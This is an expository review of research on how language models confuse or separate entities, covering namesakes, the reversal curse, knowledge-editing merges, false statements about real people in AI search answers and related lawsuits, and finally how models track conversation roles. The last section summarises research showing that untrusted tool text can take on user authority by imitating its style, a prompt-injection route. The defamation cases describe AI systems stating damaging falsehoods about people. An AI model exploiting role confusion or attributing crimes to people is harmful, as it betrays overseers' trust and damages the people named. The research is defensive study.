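where *p*_i is the share of the name's uses that refer to entity *i*. *H* is 0 if the name always refers to the same entity, and highest if it refers to each candidate equally often. For variability, they count the letters one would have to change to turn one name into another, divide by the length of the longer name, and average over all pairs of names for the entity.

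### Do mentions of the same entity end up together?

To measure how well a model separates Joe Biden from other people, Sakata and colleagues averaged the activations at every mention of him and formed a cluster around that average. They then checked what share of the cluster was mentions of Biden, and what share of all mentions of Biden were in the cluster. Roughly, the first share falls when the model mixes Biden up with someone else, and the second falls when mentions of him are scattered. They combined the two into a score that is 1 when mentions of Biden are completely separate from mentions of everyone else.

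Attention in these models covers only earlier text, so the researchers gave the model each sentence twice and used the second mention. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 160,000 sentences.

The models' overall scores were between 0.8 and 0.9 for ambiguous names and between 0.66 and 0.8 for entities with variable names. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the researchers grouped the data by name in one test and by entity in the other.

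The separation develops over the first layers. At layer 0 of Llama-2-7B, activations for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together, and by layer 8 they are clearly separated. Over the same layers, the model's overall score rose from 0.38 to 0.87 for ambiguous names and from 0.3 to 0.81 for variable ones.

Scores fell sharply when an entity's names had almost nothing in common. For example, the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia is also known as "Taugrés", and Llama-2-7B scored only 0.5 on this team.

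Like a probe, these scores show what one can read from the activations. Before measuring, the researchers reduced each activation to 20 dimensions, because even random vectors got nearly perfect scores with many dimensions. They used a method that looks for the directions that best separate the labelled entities. The measure also misses any confusion with an entity that isn't in the data. For example, it can detect that a model mixes up Barack and Michelle Obama only if the data includes both.

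The separation may affect what the model writes. Sakata and colleagues had Llama-2-7B complete sentences about when organisations were founded and where they have their headquarters, using several names for each organisation. The model gave its most common answer 71% of the time when the names were similar, but only 39% of the time when they were very different. Some of the very different names may be rare ones that the model has hardly learned, which could also explain some of the gap.

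In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers patched the activation at a mention of an entity, such as San Diego, into a question asking whether X was San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2-13B got about 74% right at best, compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat better on entities with better-separated activations, but the correlation was only 0.18, so the clustering score is a poor predictor of whether the model will pick the right entity.

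### Two people with the same name

The newest of those five models dates from 2024. Wang and Song (2026) tested current models in *When the Text Is Silent*. They used the names of 995 public figures for ordinary people in short texts, then asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna to identify each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied.

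Some texts used a celebrity's name for a person whose details contradicted the facts about the celebrity, such as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. The models recognised 93 to 99% of the famous names, but they never gave the celebrity's details instead of those in the text.

Other texts, such as one about somebody who had joined a community choir, gave no relevant information. When these texts used a celebrity's name, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the same texts used an invented name. The difference was 15 points for age and 7 for country. Of these answers, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia wouldn't reveal the mistake.

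The model may have assumed that the singer in the choir was the celebrity, which nothing in the text ruled out, even though the error looks like a merge. A one-sentence reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure, and was not that figure, removed the effect, which suggests that the model can tell the two apart. The instructions also contributed, since offering a bonus for specific answers made the error 12 points more common.

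*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) reports a similar dependence on context for people in historical sources on the Mongol world. In five cases, two people had the same name. Given only the names, all five models tested got every case wrong, which is unsurprising because identical names give no way to tell people apart. Given evidence from the sources, such as dates and family ties, the models got every case right, except that one model declined to decide one case. Evidence also helped with the opposite problem of matching names across languages and scripts, where every model got at least 86% right.

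Five cases are very few, but both studies suggest that current models can usually tell namesakes apart when the text contains clues. Neither study tests two people with the same name whom the model learned about in training, like the two Michael Jordans. An invented plumber has no stored biography that could have become mixed with the celebrity's during training.

### One person with several names

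To study splits in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) built nearly 16,000 pairs of questions that ask for the same fact under two names. They took the names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They tested 13 models, from small Pythia models to Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o-mini.

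Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It also answered that José García Castro plays baseball, but correctly answered football when the question called him Pepillo II. A model therefore sometimes answers more accurately when given a name other than the one Wikipedia prefers.

Answers were most consistent when only the punctuation, capital letters or accents in a name changed. They were much less consistent for aliases and abbreviations, and initials were especially difficult. Larger models tended to be more consistent, though not in every model family, and none was completely consistent.

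A model might store facts separately for each of an entity's names, or store one set of facts that it can reach from any of them. Nishida and colleagues compared these possibilities by counting how often each name appeared in the training data. If facts were stored separately, only the frequency of the name used in the question should affect accuracy. But accuracy often also rose with the total frequency of all the entity's names. So what a model learns about Guetta under one name seems to be partly available under the other.

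A wrong answer about Jack Back could also mean that the model never learned who he is. Either way, the model can report facts about Guetta under one name that it can't report under the other. But linking the two names would fix this only if the model had some information about Jack Back.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked inside models for single neurons that respond to one entity, which they call entity cells. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP. To find the cell for Barack Obama, they used prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama". They compared each neuron's activation with its usual level on unrelated text, and scored it by

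*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (spread of *z*)

where *z* is the standardised activation. The winner is a neuron that responds strongly and about equally to every prompt about Obama.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the 200 entities had their top neuron in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of Obama's neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level and left recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities.

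They also replaced the names in questions with "X" and, at that token, activated the neuron for the entity that had been named. On questions the model could normally answer, the correct answer was among its top five guesses 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. The 63% may be somewhat high, because they chose the activation strength separately for each entity.

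The search found the same neuron for most misspellings and rewordings of Obama's name, and for "Paris" in several languages. This is evidence against a split, at least for famous entities in this model. In other model families, the effects were weaker and less consistent across names.

But these neurons don't always separate entities. Yona and colleagues list the same neuron for Troy and Helen of Troy, for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and for Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and they measured activations at the end of the name, so the neuron may respond partly to that word. Other neurons could still distinguish Helen from the city, so the model hasn't necessarily merged the two.

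### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model also needs to detect when it has no stored information about a person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that indicate this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

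One feature was active almost only on known names, and another was active almost only on unknown ones. The first responds to "Michael Jordan" and the second to "Michael Joordan". The same features worked for all four kinds of entity, so they seem to represent familiarity in general rather than any particular entity.

The features also affect whether the model answers. Steering Gemma 2 2B's chat version with the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly every question, and it could refuse even when the player was famous. Steering with the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

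Attention is part of the explanation. Some attention heads retrieve facts from the last token of a name, and they attend to that token more when the name is known. Adding the unknown-name feature at that token reduced this attention, even for known names.

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline to answer by default. Features that promote refusals are active whenever a user asks the Assistant something, but features for recognised people suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and declines when asked about the unknown Michael Batkin. Activating the features for recognised names makes it name a sport for Batkin, sometimes chess, instead of declining.

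The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not help write. The features for recognised names were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them eventually made the model refuse. So the model seems to have recognised Karpathy, which suppressed the refusal, and then guessed a well-known paper from the right field. An invented fact of this kind can look exactly like a misbinding, even though the model need not have confused Karpathy with the paper's real authors.

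Recognising a name is different from knowing the fact being asked about. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both in the Polish Bielik models. Activations separated well-known entities from real but obscure ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00. But measures of how spread out the activations were detected wrong answers about known entities no better than checking how uncertain the model was about its first word. A trained probe reached 0.93 at detecting these wrong answers, so the activations also contained information about reliability.

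*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models with questions that asked them to choose between two scientists. In every model setting, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. In one Claude setting, for example, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. The models therefore did not seem to choose the more famous person whenever they were unsure. Wrong choices seemed to come from a specific association, such as a link between a scientist and a certain award or institution, which outweighed the detail in the question that should have decided the answer.

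### The reversal curse

A model can recall a fact about two people when prompted with one person's name but not the other's. For example, a model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" may complete that sentence correctly but fail to complete "Mary Stone's husband is". This is called the reversal curse, usually summarised as learning "A is B" but not "B is A".

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that that summary is a little misleading. The problem also occurs with relations other than "is", and swapping the names in a true sentence can make it false. A fair test has to use the correct inverse relation, such as "husband" for "wife".

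The problem arises with facts stored in the weights. When a fact is in the prompt, a model can work backwards from the fact to the person, as it does to answer "Who loves tea?"

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the curse arises partly because a model can represent the same person in two unconnected ways. When it reads "Tom Smith", it forms a representation of him in its lower layers. To write "Tom Smith", it has to form one in its upper layers. If training never connects the two, the model can't use a fact stored with the first representation when Tom is the answer. Wang and Sun call this inconsistency.

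Their second proposed cause, entanglement, is closer to a merge. Suppose one layer builds the vectors *a* and *b* for two people by adding up shared vectors *v*_i in different amounts:

*a* = Σ α_i *v*_i  and  *b* = Σ β_i *v*_i

Training changes the shared vectors, so a correction to one person can also affect the other. Let *g*_a and *g*_b be the gradients for the two people, so that moving *a* against *g*_a would reduce the error. With a learning rate η, the change to *a* in one training step is

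Δ*a* = −η‖α‖² *g*_a − η(α·β) *g*_b

The first term is the correction meant for *a*. The second is part of the correction meant for *b*, and its size depends on how much the patterns α and β overlap. If α has length one and the overlap is 0.3, each step adds 30% of *b*'s correction to *a*. Similar names tend to produce overlapping patterns, so learning something about John Smith could alter what the model stored about Joan Smith. This resembles the interference in Smolensky's scheme, but it happens during training rather than at lookup.

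Wang and Sun tested both ideas on small transformers. They trained each network on facts about one group of entities in both directions, and about a second group in one direction only, then tested the missing direction. When each entity had its own vector and no name, the networks scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right entity always ranked first.

The researchers then gave the entities two-part names, like first and last names, with ten entities sharing each part. Accuracy on the missing direction fell to zero, however deep the network was.

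To connect the two representations of each entity, they trained networks to predict the entity's internal vector instead of its name. This restored much of the ability, but performance fell as more entities shared names. In deeper networks, it could drop to near zero with 20 entities per name part. Adding a memory layer that gives each name practically its own vector helped a great deal. The same layer didn't help an ordinary transformer, which suggests that inconsistency was the main obstacle and entanglement was another.

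The remedy relies on information that a real model would not have. Wang and Sun had to specify where in the network the entities' vectors were, and the memory layer depends on the assumption that each name belongs to exactly one entity. They note that the layer would hinder learning if an entity had several names. It would presumably also give the two Michael Jordans the same vector.

### Is it really a split?

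There is a simpler explanation for the reversal curse. A model trained to continue "Tom Smith's wife is" with "Mary Stone" gets no practice at producing "Tom Smith" from "Mary Stone". It could represent each person consistently and still never have learned to get from her name to his.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this view with models trained on artificial facts. When the training data contained facts in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. The paper attributes reversal failures to the left-to-right order of training, not to a failure to understand inverse relations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that, in a simplified model, training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse facts at zero.

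Wang and Sun's results don't contradict that proof, because their networks saw both directions for one group of entities and could learn the general rule from that group. But the order of the facts can't fully explain their results, because the networks with and without names received facts in the same arrangement, and only those without names learned to reverse them. Something about having to recognise and produce names kept the other networks from learning this, at least in these small networks.

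One way to reduce the curse is to hide words during training and have the model fill them in, so that it also practises producing "Tom Smith". *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that passed reversal tests after this training. Probes and distances between activations suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries, with little sign of a single shared fact. Correct answers in both directions are therefore weak evidence that a model has one record of a couple's marriage.

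Order seems to better explain why the reverse fact is missing. A split would explain why models don't infer it by themselves, even when they have seen many other facts in both directions. It is uncertain how much a split contributes in large models, because Wang and Sun's evidence comes from small networks and invented names.

### A merge caused by editing

Developers sometimes correct a fact by changing a trained model directly, which is called knowledge editing. In models that accept pictures, a common goal is to change whom the model recognises in an image from one person to another. Wu, Ye and colleagues found in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) that this can also make the model mix up the two people in ordinary text.

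In the main example, an edit makes a model answer "Donald Trump" when shown a picture of Joe Biden. The edit should change only the model's answers about the picture. But if someone asks for Biden's full name without showing a picture, the edited model may also answer "Donald Trump".

The table shows percentages for LLaVA-1.5. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new answer, while MEND uses a second network to calculate the changes to the model. "Early" and "late" refer to layers of the language model, and the image-side edit changes only the parts that process the picture. After each edit shown, the model gave the new name for the picture used in the edit at least 98% of the time.

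| Edit | New name given for the old person in text | Old person's facts given for the picture | New person's facts given for the picture | Answers about similar pictures unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning, late layers | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| Fine-tuning, early layers | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning, image side | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 18.8 |
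| MEND, late layers | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 86.8 |
| MEND, early layers | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 | 97.2 |

The unedited model already scored 26.1% on the first measure, so the edit can't be responsible for every case, but late edits raised the score to nearly 100%.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the model first recognises who is in the picture, and later layers then retrieve facts about that person. By a late layer, the model has already recognised Biden. The easiest way for an edit there to produce the right answer is to link Biden to the name "Trump", and that link also applies when "Biden" comes from text. Consistent with this, fine-tuning the first few layers caused little confusion, and fine-tuning layers from the middle onwards caused much more.

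Answers to factual questions support the same explanation. A model with a late edit usually still named Biden's university when asked which university the man in the picture attended. The edit had merged the two men's names without replacing Biden's stored biography with Trump's. It would look successful in a test limited to identifying the man in the picture.

Editing earlier layers reduces the confusion, but the model still doesn't reliably link the picture to its new identity. Image-side fine-tuning added no confusion in text, but it changed most of the model's answers about similar pictures, and the model gave the new person's facts only about half the time.

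## Does mixing people up explain false statements about real people?

Models that nobody has edited also produce false statements about real people, and some of those statements are true of somebody else. Suppose a model writes that Dr Patel the dentist lost her licence in 2019, when she did not. The sentence could have come about in four ways:

1. A search returns one article about the dentist and another about a surgeon of the same name who did lose his licence. The model joins them into one biography.
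2. A single document discusses the dentist and a colleague, and the model attaches the colleague's lost licence to her. This is a misbinding, and the two people need not have similar names.
3. Training merged the two Drs Patel in the model's weights, so it gives her the surgeon's history even without any documents.
4. Nobody lost a licence. The model made up a plausible claim, and no second person is involved.

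A false statement reads the same whether the model mixed up two people or invented the claim, so one has to look for another person the claim is true of. Finding one is only weak evidence of a mix-up if the claim is true of many people. Many people have lost a licence or gone to prison, for example, so an invented claim may fit a namesake by chance. The evidence is stronger if several unusual details fit the same other person, or if the model cites a document about that person.

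### Biographies made of true facts

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, measured how often models combine documents about different people with the same name. Their dataset, AmbigBio, contains 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, a search system retrieved five Wikipedia passages, and a model had to write a biography using only those passages. The five models were ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5), Tulu, Vicuna and two sizes of Llama 2.

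Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and another Dick Hanley, known for American football, died in 1970. Every fact in the model's paragraph is true of one of the two men, but a reader would conclude that a single Dick Hanley died in his thirties. A biography of the explorer John Hemming combined three people, giving him a second man's school and a third man's physics degree.

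The usual way to score such texts misses the problem. FActScore splits a text into short statements and checks each one separately against Wikipedia. For a text with *n* statements,

FActScore = (1/*n*) Σ_a [Wikipedia supports statement *a*]

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The Dick Hanley biography scores 100%.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the statements by whom they seem to be about, judging only from the text. It then matches each group *i* to the real person who fits it best, and checks the group against that person's page alone:

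D-FActScore = (1/*n*) Σ_i Σ_(a in group i) [the page of person *i* supports statement *a*]

If the biography contained only the two dates, both would be in one group. The swimmer's page supports the birth date but not the death date, so the score would be 50%.

Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns show how many people each biography seems to describe and how many it draws on.

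| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | People it seems to describe | People it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The gap roughly measures how many statements are true of a namesake but not of the person the text seems to describe. It was 8 to 16 points for the two open models. ChatGPT usually noticed that the passages were about different people and wrote a separate biography for each. The ranking of the open models also changed. Llama copied more faithfully from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but Tulu was better at keeping the people apart.

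Chiang and Lee also used GPT-3.5 to score the biographies so that they could cover all 500 names. The gaps were 8.6 points for the smaller Llama, 8.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version, and 1.5 for ChatGPT. These figures are probably too low, because on the biographies that human annotators had also scored, the gap for the smaller Llama was 8.9 points by GPT-3.5's scores and 16.4 by the annotators'.

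The passages came with titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models had the information they needed to tell the people apart. They may have made these errors because a shared name gives a model two matches when it looks up an attribute. But Chiang and Lee studied only what the models wrote, so the models may still have represented the people separately.

### Does a famous person crowd out a less famous one?

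A model may also mix people up because it has seen far more text about one of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied a general form of this problem, in which two facts are worded alike except for a short clue, and the model gives the more common fact even when the clue points to the other. For example, a model asked about "Michael Jordan the professor" might answer about the basketball player because the word "professor" has too little influence on its answer.

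To measure this, call the common fact A and the rare one B. Zhang and colleagues compared how often a model gives A's answer when the clue is wrong for it and when the clue is right:

*R* = *p*(A's answer, given B's clue) / *p*(A's answer, given A's clue)

If *R* is 0, the model never gives A's answer to a question about B. If *R* is 1, the clue makes no difference.

They trained models from scratch on artificial sentences in which A was between 2 and 100 times as common as B. The results fitted

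*R* = α log(*P*/*P*_c)

where *P* is how many times as common A is, and α and *P*_c are constants. Going from 5 to 10 times as common therefore adds as much to *R* as going from 50 to 100 times. *R* also rose when the clue was short compared with the wording the two facts shared, and it rose with the size of the model. The training data contained no false statements, so the errors did not come from bad sources.

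The model may still have the rarer fact when it makes some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without the clue, then boosted the words that depended on it. This improved accuracy on their own test by 27.9%, with no further training. Changing only how the model answers probably couldn't have separated the two facts if they had completely merged in the weights.

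Not all overshadowing is identity confusion, though. In the main example, a model names Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea. It may have given the best-known North Korean regardless of the word "singer", without mixing him up with an actual singer. The experiments also used arbitrary tokens and a range of tasks, and were not designed to test facts about people with similar names.

Evidence from real entities is mixed. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models answered incorrectly, the entity they named was more popular than the correct one in about 40% to 70% of cases. One might expect about half if popularity made no difference, so this is not clearly a strong effect. In 20% to 40% of the wrong answers, the named entity also appeared together with the subject of the question more often than the correct answer did.

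Chiang and Lee found little sign that fame matters when the model has documents to read. When a biography covered only one of several people in the passages, that person was the most popular of them 45% to 55% of the time, about what random choice between two people would give. The earlier tests with pairs of scientists also showed no pull towards the more famous person. Fame may matter most when a model answers from memory and the question contains only a weak clue, which is the situation closest to Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

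### Newer models and search answers

The models in Chiang and Lee's study are several generations old, and current ones seem better at distinguishing people who share a name. In Wang and Song's tests with celebrities' names, current models used a celebrity's details only where the text left such details out.

Wang and Song's measurement of identity confusion is the best recent one, but it doesn't cover the situation in AmbigBio. Each of their texts was about one person, so the models never had to separate two sets of documents.

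Search engines that write answers face that problem all the time. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, draw on several web pages. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* describes a test of the overviews that the company Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. The test used 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026.

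Over the same period, the share of accurate answers not fully supported by their cited sources rose from 37% to 56%. Chiang and Lee's biographies have the reverse problem, since the sources can support every statement while the text as a whole is false. An overall accuracy figure does not separate these cases, so the 9% of inaccurate overviews could contain many mix-ups or very few.

### A Munich publisher and another company's scam

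The best-documented case of joined documents involves companies rather than people. In January 2026, somebody searched Google for a Munich publishing house with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One of the resulting overviews stated that the publisher billed customers for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place.

The publisher and its subsidiary took Google to the regional court LG München I (2026), which found that this statement was clearly based on a law firm's article about another company. The overview cited the article, which doesn't mention the publisher. None of the linked pages connected the two companies, so that connection came from the overview itself.

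A later overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other company, so the system could describe the two as separate, at least after Google's changes. This makes it less likely that the two were permanently merged in the model's weights, but it doesn't show what went wrong in January.

Some of the other accusations may have a different origin. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service from the publisher. The ruling was also on an interim injunction, and the court treated the link between the companies as untrue because the publisher had provided a sworn statement that Google had not effectively rebutted.

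The court held Google directly responsible because the overview made new statements of its own, and reasoned that Google could have compared them with the source pages. AmbigBio shows why such a comparison has to be done carefully. The overview would pass a check limited to whether a cited page describes fake phone calls, so the check must also cover which company the page is about.

Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. It held that users understand these answers as summaries of other people's websites, as Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains.

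### Cases about people

Browning (2026) includes *Battle v. Microsoft* in a law-review survey of AI defamation cases. Jeffery Battle, a businessman who taught about aerospace, sued in 2023 over an answer from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The answer combined his biography with the conviction of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. The first names differ only in the order of two letters, and the details of the crime fit one particular man, so coincidence is a poor explanation for the error. The case went to arbitration and produced no public finding about how Bing made the error.

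The case of the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is harder to classify. Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that he sued Google for $1.5 million over an AI Overview. He alleged that it falsely stated he was on the national sex offender registry and had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online. Reports about another man with a similar name could explain such specific statements, but MacIsaac dropped the lawsuit on 29 July 2026, before any court had established where the statements came from.

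A model can also mix up two people because they belong to the same story. The television series *Black Bird* is based on the experiences of James Keene, and in it he befriends Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in prison. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes Keene's allegation that AI Overviews stated he was serving a life sentence, at one point for the murders of three women. Hall is serving a life sentence, and Keene is not. If the allegation is right, this looks like a misbinding, because almost any text about one man also mentions the other.

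Keene complained in May 2025, and he alleges that an overview still attributed a life sentence to him in June 2026. He also alleges that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error" by its AI. In September 2026 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, but the allegations remain unproven.

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had a similar experience with ChatGPT in 2023. 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, reports that ChatGPT said he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had in fact helped to expose as a whistleblower. If ChatGPT answered from memory, the error would be a misbinding in the weights, where the model still represents Hood and the offenders as separate people but attaches their conviction to him. That does not fit neatly into any of the four routes.

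### A case of invention

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, there is no obvious second person with whom ChatGPT could have confused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia. The journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT said the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. ChatGPT also called him the group's treasurer, a post he had never held.

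The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT produced the kind of accusation that often appears in legal complaints. 蕃新聞 reports that the complaint did not accuse Walters of embezzlement, and nothing in the case suggests that ChatGPT gave him someone else's history. The error would be a misbinding if the complaint had accused another treasurer of embezzlement.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Riehl had not believed the answer. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that the answer had damaged him. These findings concern the law and how readers took the answer, so they would have been much the same if ChatGPT had taken the accusation from a real embezzler's biography.

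The activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google over statements he alleges its AI made up, including false accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit, without deciding whether his allegations were true.

None of these cases shows what happened inside a model. Even the Munich ruling, which traces a false statement to a particular article, doesn't show whether the model represented two companies as one or represented them separately and looked up the wrong one. Determining that would require the model's activations from the time of the error.

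### What share of false statements comes from mix-ups?

AmbigBio's results give a rough estimate of how many errors about people with shared names are mix-ups. Out of every 100 statements by Llama-2-13b-chat, 21.6 failed the stricter D-FActScore check, and 16.4 of those passed the ordinary one. Mix-ups therefore account for about 76% of its errors. The same calculation gives 78% for ChatGPT, which made far fewer errors, and 52% for Tulu.

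These shares are high partly because of how the test works. Every name belonged to several people, and the models had to rely on the passages, which left little room for invention. Most questions about people are not like this. Let *q* be the proportion of questions for which a search returns documents about two namesakes, *g* the gap between the two scores, and *u* the percentage of statements with no support at all. If *u* is the same for every question, the share of errors due to mix-ups is

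*qg* / (*u* + *qg*)

Nobody knows *q* for ordinary searches. If *q* were 10%, the share would fall to about 10% for Tulu, 24% for Llama and 27% for ChatGPT. The share would be even lower for models that answer from memory if they invent more, and for current models if they have become better at telling namesakes apart.

Chiang and Lee cite an estimate that ambiguous entities affect about 23% of the questions in AmbigNQ, a dataset for studying ambiguity. The rate is probably lower for ordinary questions, but nearly every search for a person with a common name may be ambiguous.

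The calculation covers only namesakes whose documents the model reads together. It leaves out cases like those of Keene and Hood, where the other person has a different name. The lawsuits can't make up for this omission, because people sue over damaging errors and rarely over minor ones, such as a model naming the wrong university.

Identity confusion therefore explains a large share of errors when a model writes from documents about namesakes, at least in the older models that Chiang and Lee tested. The evidence doesn't establish what share it explains of false statements about people in general. My calculation suggests it's a minority, but that depends on a guess about how often namesakes appear together. A better estimate would need a random sample of real questions about people, with annotators checking whether each false statement in the answers is true of somebody else in the model's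 sources.

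## Does a model keep itself, the user and assigned characters apart?

Alice, Bob and the two Drs Patel are people a text describes, but a conversation also has participants who write it. The model has to keep track of which text came from the user, which it wrote itself and which came from a web page or file, because a request from the user should count for more than the same words on a web page.

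All this text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. The software around the model inserts tags that mark each part's role, meaning its source in the conversation. The usual roles are system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant (the model's replies) and tool (search results and other outside data). Models that reason in writing also have a role for their reasoning.

### Role probes

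*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses a linear probe to test whether a model keeps these roles apart. For each token, this role probe estimates from the model's activations how likely it is that the token belongs to each role. The probe was trained on passages of web text, each placed inside the tags for all five roles in turn. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only what the tags do to the activations. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might only learn to recognise questions, because users' messages differ from the model's replies in style as well as in their tags.

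They first applied the probe to a short gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows the result for the model's reasoning before its reply.

| Tags on the conversation | Average probability that this part is reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags on everything | 85% |

With the correct tags, the user's messages and the model's replies scored only 3% and 5%, so the probe could distinguish the roles. Although it had learned only from tags, it still recognised the reasoning when the tags were missing or wrong. The style of the reasoning, with phrases such as "The user wants", was apparently enough for the probe to recognise it.

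The researchers found the same result in four models, using 200 real conversations. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, the probe still gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88%, and never gave the tool role more than 20%. Text from an untrusted source can therefore gain the authority of a trusted source by resembling its text, which weakens any security measure that relies on tags alone.

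The later a token came, the lower it scored as system text on the probe, and inserting system tags did not change the score. Ye and colleagues think this explains why system instructions lose priority as they get longer.

The probe measures one direction for each role, and these directions respond to style as well as to tags. The researchers conclude that the boundaries between roles dissolve inside the model. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the model could also record the tags in other directions that style doesn't affect.

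### Does a model recognise its own messages?

Many models seem to keep some record of which messages are their own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations in 25 open models when the same short text appeared as an assistant, user or system message. The researchers wrote the texts themselves, as neutral descriptions, so only the tags and their accompanying formatting could show whose message it was.

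Let *D*_AU be the distance between the activations for the assistant and user versions of a text, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

*R*_A = *D*_US / [(*D*_AU + *D*_AS) / 2]

The ratio *R*_A is small when the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. The user and system roles have their own ratios, calculated the same way. A layer counts as marking the model's own messages if *R*_A is the smallest of the three for at least 80% of the texts. Thirteen of the 25 models had such a layer beyond the first third of the network.

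Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message. Seven models could tell their own messages from the others. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others. All seven were among the 13 models with the mark. If the mark and the ability were unrelated, the chance of that would be 0.004.

To test whether the models use the mark, the researchers edited eight directions in every layer of six of the seven models. They replaced the values for the model's own message with those the same text has as a user message, and changed nothing else. The rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less in every model. The opposite edit made every model claim users' messages as its own more often, though only slightly in some. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about the message's content and about arithmetic.

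The edits also affected a number-guessing game in which nobody asked who had written each message. In one message, the writer said they had chosen the secret number. If the model wrote that message, it should wait for the user to guess. Otherwise, it should guess. In the models that could play the game without edits, changing the mark shifted which role the model took.

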